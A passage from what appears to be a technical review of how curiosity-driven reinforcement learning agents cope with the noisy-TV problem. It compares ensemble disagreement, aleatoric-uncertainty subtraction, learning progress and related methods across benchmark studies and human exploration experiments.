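The agent sees each TV picture only once, so the visit count n for each picture never exceeds 1. If the reward depended on a perfect count, it would not fade. With a real predictor the reward could still fade, because some of what the predictor learns carries over to similar pictures.

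## When does disagreement between models fade, and when does it persist?

RND rewards an agent for unfamiliar images, so the agent can keep getting rewards from a TV that never repeats a picture. Ensemble disagreement instead rewards the agent when several models of the world make different predictions. No model can predict static, but models that have seen enough of it all predict the same uniform grey, so the agent gets no reward even though the predictions are wrong. How well this works depends on how much noise the agent has to watch first, and on whether the models disagree only where the agent still has something to learn.

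### Five models and their variance

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, gave an agent five forward models, each of which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The models start from different random weights. Each also trains on its own sample of the agent's experience, drawn at random with replacement, so a transition may appear several times in one model's sample and not at all in another's. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

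r = average over the models of ‖f_k(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here f_k(x, a) is model k's prediction for observation x and action a, and f̄(x, a) is the mean of the five predictions.

The idea comes from query by committee, a method that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992 for choosing which examples to label. Several models train on the examples labelled so far, and the learner asks for labels where they disagree most, which it can find without knowing the right answers. An agent can likewise compute its models' disagreement before it acts, whereas it can compute a prediction error only afterwards.

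Pathak and colleagues argue that noise stops producing reward because all five models minimise squared error and so approach the same average picture. Their prediction error stays high, but the variance between their predictions shrinks.

The reward has to compare the models' predictions rather than their errors. If the outcome is 0.5 and two models predict 0.3 and 0.7, their errors are the same size even though they disagree. A variant that rewarded the variance of the errors did much worse on Atari games.

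### The coin and the TV under disagreement

If each model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from the share of heads in its own sample, the variance among the estimates after n flips is about 0.25/n. The reward is therefore about 0.0025 after 100 flips and 0.00025 after 1,000. It fades at the same rate as information gain, which is about 0.5/n nats.

For the 100-pixel TV, the pixel variances add up to 25/n. A new switch position earns at most 0.25, the variance when half the models predict "on" and half "off". An agent that always took the larger reward would therefore look at the TV about 100 times before trying the switch.

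That figure assumes that the models ignore the picture currently on the screen, but a forward model receives that picture as input and has to learn that it has no bearing on the next one. If the model forecasts each pixel as a weighted sum of the 100 current pixels plus a constant, it has to estimate 101 numbers per pixel instead of one. The variance is then about 101 times as large, and the agent needs about 10,000 looks.

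### The original noise tests

Pathak and colleagues first used a handwritten-digit test much like the one Hou and colleagues later used for LPM, with predictable 0s and unpredictable 1s. Prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the 1s, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both digits.

They then used the maze from Burda and colleagues' large-scale study. Disagreement and prediction error worked about equally well without the TV, but disagreement worked better when the TV was present. The agents again received the task reward as well, so this result doesn't prove that the TV had stopped giving them curiosity reward.

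The last test used Atari games in which the controller repeated the previous action half the time. The agents trained without access to the score. Those using disagreement outscored those using prediction error, although they started more slowly in Pong. Disagreement's resistance to noise did not make it worse on the ordinary, nearly deterministic games, where it did as well as the older methods or slightly better.

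Only the digit test measured the reward itself. The repeated actions are also an easy kind of noise for an ensemble, because each step has just two possible outcomes and the models' predictions can soon converge on the average of the two.

### Planning to disagree

Because disagreement doesn't depend on the actual outcome, an agent can look for it in imagined futures. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, built an agent called MAX that does this. Its models predict probabilities instead of single outcomes, and its reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their forecasts:

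reward = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts

This is the formula for expected information gain, with the models representing the agent's beliefs. If two models each give a coin a 50% chance of heads, the reward is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average forecast is still 50%, but each model's own forecast has lower entropy, so the reward is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats.

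Shyam and colleagues tested MAX in a chain of 50 states where the effects of "left" and "right" were swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two methods that pursue novelty only after finding it by chance had tried 40% after 60 episodes. MAX's advantage comes from its planning as well as its reward. It sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states, which is the kind of double counting that CIG later addressed.

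Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extended the approach to images with an agent called Plan2Explore. It works in a cycle:

1. A world model learns to compress images into short codes and to predict how the codes change.
2. Five small networks learn to predict the features of the next image from the current code and action.
3. The agent imagines sequences of actions inside the world model and trains its policy to reach codes where the five networks disagree.
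4. It carries out the policy, adds what it observes to its data and starts again.

After exploring without any task, the Plan2Explore agent receives a reward function and learns the task in imagination. On 20 standard simulated control tasks, it came close to an agent that had received the task reward throughout. A simulated cheetah trained only to run forward could not run backward or flip, but Plan2Explore's model supported all three behaviors. A version that could plan only one step beyond its past experience did worse. These results show that seeking disagreement leads to useful data, but the tasks had no added TV, so they don't test whether disagreement fades on noise.

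### How many samples are enough?

Plan2Explore's reward is the plain variance of the predictions, which Sekar and colleagues derive from information gain by assuming that the noise is the same everywhere. For a single quantity with Gaussian noise of variance s², and predictions that vary among the models with variance V, the expected information gain is

½ ln(1 + V/s²)

or about V/(2s²) when V is small. Dividing by s² matters if some things are noisier than others. Suppose an agent has measured two quantities 50 times each, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 100. Another measurement of either is worth about 0.01 nats. But the variance among the models is 0.02 for the first quantity and 2 for the second, so plain disagreement pays 100 times as much for the noisier one. It takes 100 times as many samples to bring the two rewards level.

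Sekar and colleagues write that their approach also works when noise differs between states, because it then measures information about the average outcome. In the formula, the value of that information also depends on the noise. Variance still fades for every source of noise, but the agent attends to the noisiest sources longest.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information gain itself goes to zero if the agent's beliefs allow for the true dynamics and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. For smooth dynamics, they also give an upper bound that shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of inputs and α measures smoothness. With α = 2, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data for two inputs and 4,096 times as much for 20. This is a worst-case rate, and an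 agent that chooses its data well may do better, but information gain can still take a very long time to fade.

MAX had this problem even though its reward accounts for noise. Shyam and colleagues turned the leftmost state of the chain, next to the starting point, into a trap where the agent moved right or stayed put with equal probability. The models disagreed about the trap because each model's predictions depended on which outcomes it had been trained on. That disagreement outweighed the weaker signal from the unexplored states on the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly.

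More recent tests suggest that the delay is often tolerable. Joseph and colleagues let agents redraw the colours of a grid world's floor, or of an orb, at random by using the otherwise unused "drop" action. Plan2Explore and CIG kept solving all three tasks, while agents using RND, prediction error and other rewards almost never did. The two ensemble methods are immune to such noise only in the limit, although Joseph and colleagues describe them as immune by construction. Plan2Explore explored less of another maze when its wall colours changed at random.

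### Models that agree too soon

An ensemble can also ignore noise because its members hardly disagree about anything. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in 100. There is a 90% chance that its first ten flips are all heads, in which case every list resampled from them contains only heads. Five models trained on those lists to forecast the share of heads would all forecast 100%, even though the coin can land tails.

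Neural networks also differ in their starting weights, and some later systems rely on that alone. Joseph and colleagues train all five models on the same data, without resampling. *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses disagreement to explore for autonomous driving, also trains its predictors on the same batches. Different starting weights help if they lead to different forecasts in unfamiliar situations, which they don't always do.

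Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that process graphs such as molecules or road maps. Networks that started with different weights ended up making nearly the same predictions. On a map of traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere, including far from the training data, and sometimes rose at the points it had trained on. On classification tasks, using five networks instead of one raised the probability of the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in classic image benchmarks, and using ten did no better. Vieira et al. link the problem to the way these networks average information from neighbouring points, so it may be milder in other designs.

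Disagreement may also depend on network size. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks grew, for reasons that remain unclear, and that it did not fall steadily with more data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a possible mechanism. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of 100 independent models, the variance between members is a hundredth of the variance between single models, even though the models have learned nothing more. An ensemble of large networks would show the same drop if each network behaved like an average of many smaller ones.

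Shared training targets can remove disagreement too. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) compares several estimates of future reward trained on the same targets. In a maze, their variance ended near 0.00000009, while a bonus based on visit counts was still about 0.0003. The method therefore uses the counts as its reward. Preserving the disagreement would have required different targets or a different kind of ensemble.

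This estimation failure is the opposite of the noisy TV problem. The agent quickly loses its reward for noise, but also its reward for trying the switch.

### Errors that all the models share

Even models that differ can make the same mistake. Suppose the lamp is on in the first two positions of the switch and all five models predict "on" for the third. If it is off, they are all wrong, but the agent gets no reward for trying that position because the models agree. Prediction error would at least give the agent a reward after it tried the position.

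Errors that all the models share earn no reward, whether they come from noise or from ignorance. This can help an agent escape a trap that contains no randomness. Savinov and Lillicrap's agent kept tagging walls because its single model could not capture the physics of its gadget. If five such models came to make the same blurred prediction, a reward based on their disagreement would fade and the agent would no longer be trapped. But it would also have no reason to discover that its models were too simple.

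*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. A reward for disagreement between two such models would therefore miss most of the questions that both get wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

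*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

These percentages don't apply to an agent's forward models, which are much smaller and keep learning from new observations. But they usually share both their architecture and their data. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models with the same architecture had more errors in common, so there is little reason to expect an agent's ensemble to avoid shared errors.

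### Disagreement that experience barely reduces

Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys follow the laws of physics, but predicting where each one will end up is so hard that an agent rewarded for prediction error might never stop playing with them. Rewarding disagreement between models instead solves this if the models settle on the same average forecast, but if each model keeps making its own detailed guess, the agent is still rewarded for playing with the keys.

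Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, report that agents seeking novelty tend to prefer chaotic movements, such as throwing, flipping and poking objects. In such movements, small differences grow. Suppose two models' predictions of how an object leaves the robot's hand differ by 0.001, and the difference doubles with every bounce. After ten bounces it is about 1. If further training halves the initial difference, the predictions take just one more bounce to differ by as much. The disagreement does reflect ignorance, but practice reduces that ignorance very slowly.

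Agents that spend their time this way neglect careful arrangements such as stacks. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added a second reward, for regularity, which is high when the same spatial relations recur among the objects. A simulated robot arm trained on both rewards built towers during free play and later did substantially better at assembly tasks. Their world models were ensembles of graph networks, so the collapse that Vieira and colleagues describe evidently doesn't stop every such ensemble from guiding exploration.

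Disagreement may also persist when an agent plans in imagination, because its world model can generate situations that never occur in the real environment. The ensemble may disagree about these situations, and the agent can never collect the data that would resolve the disagreement. A policy trained to maximise imagined disagreement is rewarded for seeking such situations until the world model stops generating them.

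### Language models that disagree with themselves

Disagreement has also become a reward for training language models. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use it in a system where one model, the Challenger, writes mathematical questions and another, the Solver, learns by answering them. The Challenger already earned a reward for questions on which the Solver's answers were split. Selvendran and Zhang added a reward for disagreement among three solvers:

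- The current Solver, a version of Qwen3-4B, at a sampling temperature of 0.7.
- The same Solver, with the same weights, at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its choice of words more random.
- Llama-3.2-3B, a different model, at a temperature of 0.7.

Each of the three solvers answers a question ten times and submits its most common answer. The reward is the entropy of the submitted answers, scaled to be 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if two agree and 1 if all differ.

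The first two solvers know exactly the same things, so any disagreement between them comes from sampling. Selvendran and Zhang don't report how often they disagreed, but the average and spread of the reward allow an estimate. If all three solvers answered every question, the results were roughly as follows:

| | First batch | Eighth and last batch |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 17% | 7% |
| Two agree | 51% | 51% |
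| All three differ | 31% | 42% |

Whenever all three differ, the Solver has disagreed with itself. That happened on at least 31% of the questions in the first batch and at least 42% in the last. These figures are minimums because the Solver may also have disagreed with itself when two of the three agreed.

If the second solver had always submitted the same answer as the first, the average reward would have been at least 21% lower in the first batch and at least 25% lower in the last. It could have been as much as 70% and 66% lower, if the second solver was the odd one out every time two agreed. Some of the remaining reward would be sampling noise too, because chance also affects which answer Llama gives most often. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, two sets of ten attempts have different most common answers about 39% of the time.

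Disagreement of this kind is somewhat informative, since a question is probably hard for a model that keeps changing its answer, but the Challenger's original reward already measured that. To isolate the disagreement between models, one could run the same Solver twice at the same temperature and subtract its disagreement with itself. Selvendran and Zhang report no such comparison.

The reward also lacks the mechanism that makes disagreement fade in Pathak and colleagues' agent, whose models train on the transitions they disagree about. Here, the solvers stay fixed while the Challenger trains, and average disagreement rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over the eight batches. The Challenger may have found questions at the edge of the solvers' abilities, but it could earn the same reward with vague questions or with long calculations in which each solver makes a different mistake.

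A Solver trained on the resulting questions scored 1.34 points higher than the baseline on competition mathematics and 0.60 points lower on easier word problems. The new method also gave the Challenger an extra round of training, so the gain may not come from the disagreement reward at all.

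## Which repairs hold up when they are tested side by side?

Most of the experiments described so far compared a single repair with plain prediction error. In the few studies that tested several repairs in the same noisy environment, RND usually gets trapped, ensembles usually avoid the trap, and the researchers' own method nearly always performs best. The studies otherwise rank the methods differently, partly because they use different kinds of noise, which favour different methods.

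### Subtracting the predicted noise

The earliest of these comparisons introduced a repair of its own. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, built the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), which predicts how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts that from its prediction error. One network makes two forecasts for every pixel of the next observation, an average value and a variance v. The reward is

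r = squared prediction error − η · (sum of the predicted variances)

where η sets how heavily the predicted noise counts. This is the method that took about 400 steps to bring its reward to zero in Hou and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

The network learns both forecasts by minimising, for each pixel,

(squared error) / v + λ · ln v

A higher v shrinks the first term but raises the second, so the network can't lower the total by predicting huge variances everywhere. The best value is v = e/λ, where e is the pixel's average squared error. An agent watching pure noise therefore earns, on average and per pixel,

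e · (1 − η/λ)

With η = 1 and λ = 1, the reward for watching noise is zero. With η = 1 and λ = 10, the predicted variance is only a tenth of the true variance, so the agent keeps 90% of the reward that prediction-error curiosity would give it. With η = 2 and λ = 1, the agent receives a penalty for watching noise that is as large as the reward prediction-error curiosity would give it.

Subtracting v has a weakness, because the best v matches the average error whatever its cause, including the agent's ignorance. If v matches the error before the agent has learned to predict the lamp, the agent gets no reward for learning about it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove only noise. They add that the predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent is supposed to go.

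### Random pictures in MiniGrid, Mario and Space Invaders

They first compared the methods in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms and doors. The action "done" has no use in these worlds, so they made it the remote control for a noisy TV. Whenever the agent chose it, random numbers filled about half of its next observation. In mazes of four and six rooms, AMA explored almost as well with the TV as without it, and ensemble disagreement also continued to explore well. RND and plain prediction error explored well without the TV but badly with it.

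The results were different in the video games Mario and Space Invaders. Here an extra action replaced the next frame with a random greyscale photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The agents trained on intrinsic reward alone, and the researchers judged how far they had explored by the game score, which in Mario is the distance covered.

These tests also included inverse-dynamics curiosity, a form of prediction-error curiosity that leaves out whatever the agent can't influence. A network learns to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and the agent predicts only the features that the network uses to do this. Static on a distant TV doesn't help identify the agent's actions, so the features can ignore it. But if the agent switches the TV on itself, the network can use the picture to identify that action.

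Without the TV, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better than AMA. With it, both got trapped, ensembles were unreliable, and only AMA kept exploring well. In a further test in Mario, Mavor-Parker and colleagues replaced the photographs with frames in which every pixel was random. Ensembles did considerably worse than with photographs, and again only AMA avoided a collapse. Its score slipped somewhat late in training, but the other curiosity methods showed a similar late decline when trained for longer, so the likely cause is that familiar parts of the game had stopped giving reward.

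Ensembles probably failed on random pixels because their models take so long to agree. The models needed about 10,000 looks at the earlier 100-pixel TV, and a frame in these games has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues decided against using sticky actions as their noise. The controller repeats actions at random whatever the agent does, so they concluded that an agent can't trap itself that way. Burda and colleagues' agent in Montezuma's Revenge is a counterexample, because it could choose to stand where a repeated action would change the whole screen.

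### A trap that came with the game

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a car through mazes, reaches banks and avoids the police. The banks move to random places each time the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity explored at first, then repeatedly drove in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

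When the researchers gave the same agent AMA's subtraction, it no longer fell into the trap. Most of the other methods seemed largely unaffected by the trap, but they didn't explore especially well.

The version of AMA that predicts raw pixels instead learned that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it left the banks alone and drove around undisturbed. Its episodes became so long that some outlasted the 10 million steps of training. The agent explored well in two of the five runs, explored extremely well in another two, and stopped exploring in the fifth.

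Exploration was measured by the average number of pixels the car covered in an episode, which favours long episodes. By that measure, four of the five runs succeeded. But the goal of the game is to reach the banks, and this agent had an incentive to avoid them.

### LPM in a valley, a maze and Atari

Hou and colleagues compared LPM, their learning-progress method, with AMA and several other methods. One test used MountainCar, in which a car drives around a valley and the agent observes its position and speed. They divided these observations into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

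| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

EDT and EME reward the agent for reaching states that are far, by a learned measure, from others it has seen.

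LPM lost the least when noise was added and came first with noise, but its lead there is uncertain. Hou and colleagues ran each method five times and report a spread of 14.6 points for LPM and 5.0 for ensembles. If these are standard deviations, LPM's lead of 6 points has a standard error of about 7. The ensemble's lead of 15 points without noise is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the table's evidence that the ensemble explores more without noise is stronger than its evidence that LPM explores more with noise.

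Because the car freezes, the results depend on more than the reward. An agent that set the extra control at random would lose half its steps, even if noise didn't attract it. A TV also can't explain AMA's low coverage without any noise. AMA's predicted variance may have included error that the agent could have learned to remove.

The next test was a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 states, run in one noise-free version and two noisy ones. In the first noisy version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the second, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random CIFAR-10 photograph. According to the paper's text, LPM visited the most states in all three versions, with an average of 1,347.6, which was 95.3 more than the runner-up. But according to a figure caption, EDT visited the most in the noise-free version, with 1,276.1, and LPM visited 1,434.0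 with the noisy wall and 1,340.0 with the photographs. For LPM's average to be right, it must have visited about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than EDT. So the caption is probably correct that EDT did best without noise, although LPM had the highest average.

These numbers also imply that LPM visited about 165 more states with the noisy wall than without it. Noise shouldn't help an agent that ignores it. The wall may have drawn the agent into the middle room, or results may vary this much by chance, in which case an average lead of 95 states is weaker evidence than it looks.

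In the Atari tests, the agents received the game score as well as intrinsic reward, and two added idle actions introduced noise by replacing the screen with a random photograph. LPM did best in four of six comparisons. The noise reduced its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, while its score in Ms. Pac-Man rose by 0.3%. EME had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but the noise reduced that score to zero.

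Hou and colleagues also ran LPM on Montezuma's Revenge without added noise. It reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million. LPM's intrinsic reward shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new part of the game. A reward that merely ignores noise could fade and never return, but this spike suggests that LPM's reward can still respond to something new late in training.

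### CIG and the recoloured floor

Joseph and colleagues, who designed CIG, ran the most controlled of these comparisons. They tested seven methods with the same world model and policy training procedure, so that only the reward differed. None of the agents received any task reward. In MiniGrid, they counted how often an agent happened to solve the task while exploring.

Only CIG and Plan2Explore kept solving these tasks once the agents could recolour the floor or an orb at random. CIG succeeded more often than Plan2Explore on each task. Both use the same ensemble, so CIG probably did better because it doesn't count the same information twice, rather than because it resists noise better.

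Without noise, CIG did not always perform best. On the task with the most obstacles, APT solved the maze about twice as often. APT rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those in its recent experience, which suits a maze where useful objects are scattered. When noise was added, the same reward drew the agent to it.

Joseph and colleagues also tested simulated robots, including a four-legged one exploring a maze in which the agent could change the wall colours at random. CIG kept nearly all of its coverage, Plan2Explore lost some, and RND and APT barely left the start. But RND and APT had also stalled early in the version without noise, apparently before they had learned to walk properly, so their poor coverage is weak evidence about the effect of the noise.

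In another task, a robot arm pressed buttons in a 3 × 3 grid, where each press switched the button and its neighbours on or off. In the noisy version, pressing the centre button also changed the robot's colours at random. RND, which had failed in the noisy grid worlds, kept most of its coverage despite this noise. A method that multiplies Plan2Explore's disagreement by a bonus for novelty within the episode increased its coverage when the noise was added, reaching the highest of any method. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this improvement. Over all twelve tasks, CIG had the best average, and its estimated chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task was at least 79%.

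### Why the rankings conflict

AMA ranked first in its designers' tests but near the bottom in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test. Agents using ensemble disagreement ignored the noise in MiniGrid but were distracted by it in Mario.

Part of the explanation is that an agent can walk away from a noisy wall but not from a remote control. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent still covered every state of a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, but full coverage doesn't show how long the agent lingered there. With a remote control, it also matters what else the button does. In MountainCar it stops the car, and in the MiniGrid tests it does nothing useful. In the puzzle, the agent also has to press the button that triggers the noise, so an agent drawn to it may still discover new patterns, which may be why RND did so well there.

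The method's input can matter as much as the noise itself. Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Every cell in the left half always shows the same picture, while those in the right half show a random one on every visit. After each agent had taken 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how badly its model predicted the pictures on the left.

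| Reward | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent in the left half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, their own method | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| RND, given the cell's coordinates | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| None, random actions | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Learning progress over one update | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| RND, given the picture | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | About 0% | 7.11 |

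RND did better than random exploration when it received each cell's coordinates, which soon become familiar. When it received the random pictures, which never become familiar, it did almost as badly as prediction error. Someone who ran only one version could have reported that RND solves the noisy-TV problem or that it fails completely, depending on the version.

Learning progress did worse than random exploration here, although it won most of Hou and colleagues' tests. The two versions measure different things: Bhaskara and Wang measured how much the model's error fell on a picture it had just trained on, which produces the false progress on noise that LPM avoids. The researchers also point out that random exploration is hard to beat in an open grid, because an agent that wanders aimlessly is likely to end up in the left half anyway.

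The number of different noisy pictures matters too. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so an agent could in principle learn them all, and RND's reward for them would then fade. There are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible random frames of 7,056 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. The noise in Joseph and colleagues' tests was far simpler. In one task, it changed only the colour of a single orb, which three numbers can describe, so the models in an ensemble had much less to average out. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that ensembles fail when a trap contains many novel states, which would fit both their own results and the later ones.

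Tuning can change a ranking completely. In MiniGrid with the TV, AMA found 92 new states with λ = 0.1, 5 with λ = 1 and 3 with λ = 10, all with η = 1. By the formula above, λ = 1 should have removed the reward for noise exactly. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, MiniGrid's observations are so sparse that the network tends not to predict variance, and a lower λ compensates for this. In Mario, λ = 1 worked well. Setting λ = 10 and η = 2 gave the longest distance of any setting without the TV (1,092) but the shortest with it (451), so tuning AMA without the TV would have selected the setting most vulnerable to noise.

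For MiniGrid, the researchers chose other settings, such as the learning rate, based on the total number of states an agent visited with and without the TV. That is reasonable for a comparison, but a designer who doesn't know where the trap is can't tune settings this way. CIG needs no settings beyond those of its ensemble. But its rivals used the defaults from their original papers, and some of those defaults were made for long episodes of real experience rather than the 15 imagined steps that every agent planned with here.

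Most of the comparisons also rest on few runs, typically five per method. With so few, one agent that stops exploring, as in Bank Heist, can move a method several places in the ranking. Hou et al. and Joseph et al. each report a method that explored more with noise than without, which may be due to chance.

Finally, the researchers in all four studies were testing their own methods. This can tilt a comparison even if nobody does anything improper, because people who design a repair have usually noticed a particular flaw in the older methods and naturally choose a test that exposes it. LPM and CIG don't appear in each other's comparisons, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is better.

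Fewer comparisons come from researchers with no stake in any of these methods. *ARM-FM* (2025) compared three of them to find a strong baseline for a different approach. Inverse-dynamics curiosity consistently beat RND and ensemble disagreement on MiniGrid tasks where the agent has to find a key and open a door, none of which included a noisy TV. Hou and colleagues found something similar in a grid with deadly lava, where inverse-dynamics curiosity did about as well as LPM and clearly better than the rest. A designer who expects little noise could reasonably choose inverse-dynamics curiosity, even though it did worst in the noisy MountainCar.

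### Escape in time, but not at the optimum

These comparisons address only one of the three standards of escape, escape in time. The researchers give every agent a limited number of steps and measure how much it explores within them. The result holds only for that number of steps and that kind of noise.

Side-by-side tests can't show whether the reward for noise would eventually reach zero, since a method that fails within 10 million steps might still escape the trap later. Most of these tests record only coverage, score or success, not the reward for noise. An agent may stay away from a noisy TV because the TV no longer gives it any reward, or because the agent never learned how much reward the TV gives.

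For the same reason, they provide little evidence about whether an optimal agent would escape the traps. These agents learn imperfect policies and may miss the behaviour that would earn them the most reward. An agent that ignores the TV might return to it if it had a better learning algorithm. None of the environments contained an encryption device or a machine that dispenses new coins, the kinds of traps that would tempt an agent whose reward correctly ignores plain noise.

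This standard also requires a measure of what the designer wanted, and coverage is a poor one. In Joseph and colleagues' grid worlds, APT and a method that rewards novelty within each episode spread their visits most evenly, yet usually solved fewer tasks than CIG. In the noisy version of the maze with the most obstacles, APT spread its visits more evenly than any other method but almost never solved the maze. Bhaskara and Wang's measure, error on the learnable pictures, is closer to a stated target. The agent rewarded by visit counts did badly on it, even though that agent spent more of its final steps among the learnable pictures than the better version of RND did.

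## Do people, the usual model for artificial curiosity, avoid noise?

Designers often defend learning progress by saying that people explore this way. Hou and colleagues, for example, say that LPM is inspired by neuroscience findings that people monitor their own learning progress, and that this makes human exploration naturally robust to noisy TVs. The study they cite, *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), recorded people's choices, not their brain activity. A later experiment seems to contradict it. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people kept returning to a region where everything happened at random and there was nothing to win.

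### Four families of monsters

Ten and colleagues recruited 400 people online and analysed the choices of 382. On each trial, a participant picked one of four families of monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. Everyone first played each family 15 times, then chose freely for 250 trials. In three families, a monster's appearance determined which food it liked. In the fourth, the preferred food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

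The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. The groups divided their time as follows:

| What determined the food | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two varying features | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
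| Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The table doesn't show people avoiding noise. Those who were trying to learn spent about 92 of their 250 trials on the random family, more than on any other, although there was nothing in it to learn. They had some reason to, because the test would cover all four families and the random one was the only one left to study once they had mastered the others. They also learned more overall, with 88 of the 196 mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who chose freely.

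The evidence for learning progress comes from a model of individual choices. The model scores each family by a weighted sum of the participant's recent success rate and recent learning progress, and predicts that people will tend to choose families with high scores. Each participant has their own weights, which can be negative. The model with both measures fitted best for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of those who chose freely, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

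Using both success rate and progress improved the model's predictions only modestly. Judging by the reported fit, the combined model gave the family a participant chose a typical probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for random choice. The better of the two models that used only one measure would have given about 36%.

A better fit also doesn't mean that progress attracted people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 for those who chose freely and 0.06 for those told to learn. The weights varied so widely around these low averages that at least a sixth of each group must have had a negative weight, meaning that they tended to move away from families where their success rate was changing.

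### Progress or luck?

Ten and colleagues measured progress as the absolute difference between a participant's success rates in the first ten and the last nine of their 15 most recent trials with a family. Like Colas and colleagues, they used the absolute value so that the measure would also pick up forgetting. But it also picks up luck, so someone guessing at the random monsters would show "progress" of about 14 percentage points on average, while someone who always answered correctly for a mastered family would show none. A person who maximised this measure would therefore prefer the random family to a mastered one.

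Even so, people guided mainly by progress chose the random family less often than people who preferred low success rates. This comparison favors learning progress, because nobody can do better than 50% on the random family in the long run, so a preference for low success rates leads people to choose it. After about 80 trials, those with that preference increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one, even if they had not yet mastered the learnable one.

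Of the people guided by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who preferred low success rates. This suggests that following progress helps people learn, but the researchers grouped participants by their choices instead of assigning them strategies, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how quickly they learned.

### Fifty pictures with nothing behind them

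Modirshanechi and colleagues had people look for money instead. Participants moved through an environment of 61 states, each shown as a picture, by clicking one of three discs below it. Three of the states were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six formed a path to the goals, and two were traps from which a participant had to start the path again. The remaining 50 made up a random region with no reward. One disc in the fourth state of the path led to a random picture in this region. From there, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture.

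Participants had to reach any goal five times, and each search counted as one episode. They knew there were three goals and what each was worth, but not how many states there were or how the states were connected. In practice they could find only one goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others at the end of the path was about one in 100 million. That goal was worth 2 francs for some participants, 3 for others and 4 for the rest, so the groups had different incentives to keep looking.

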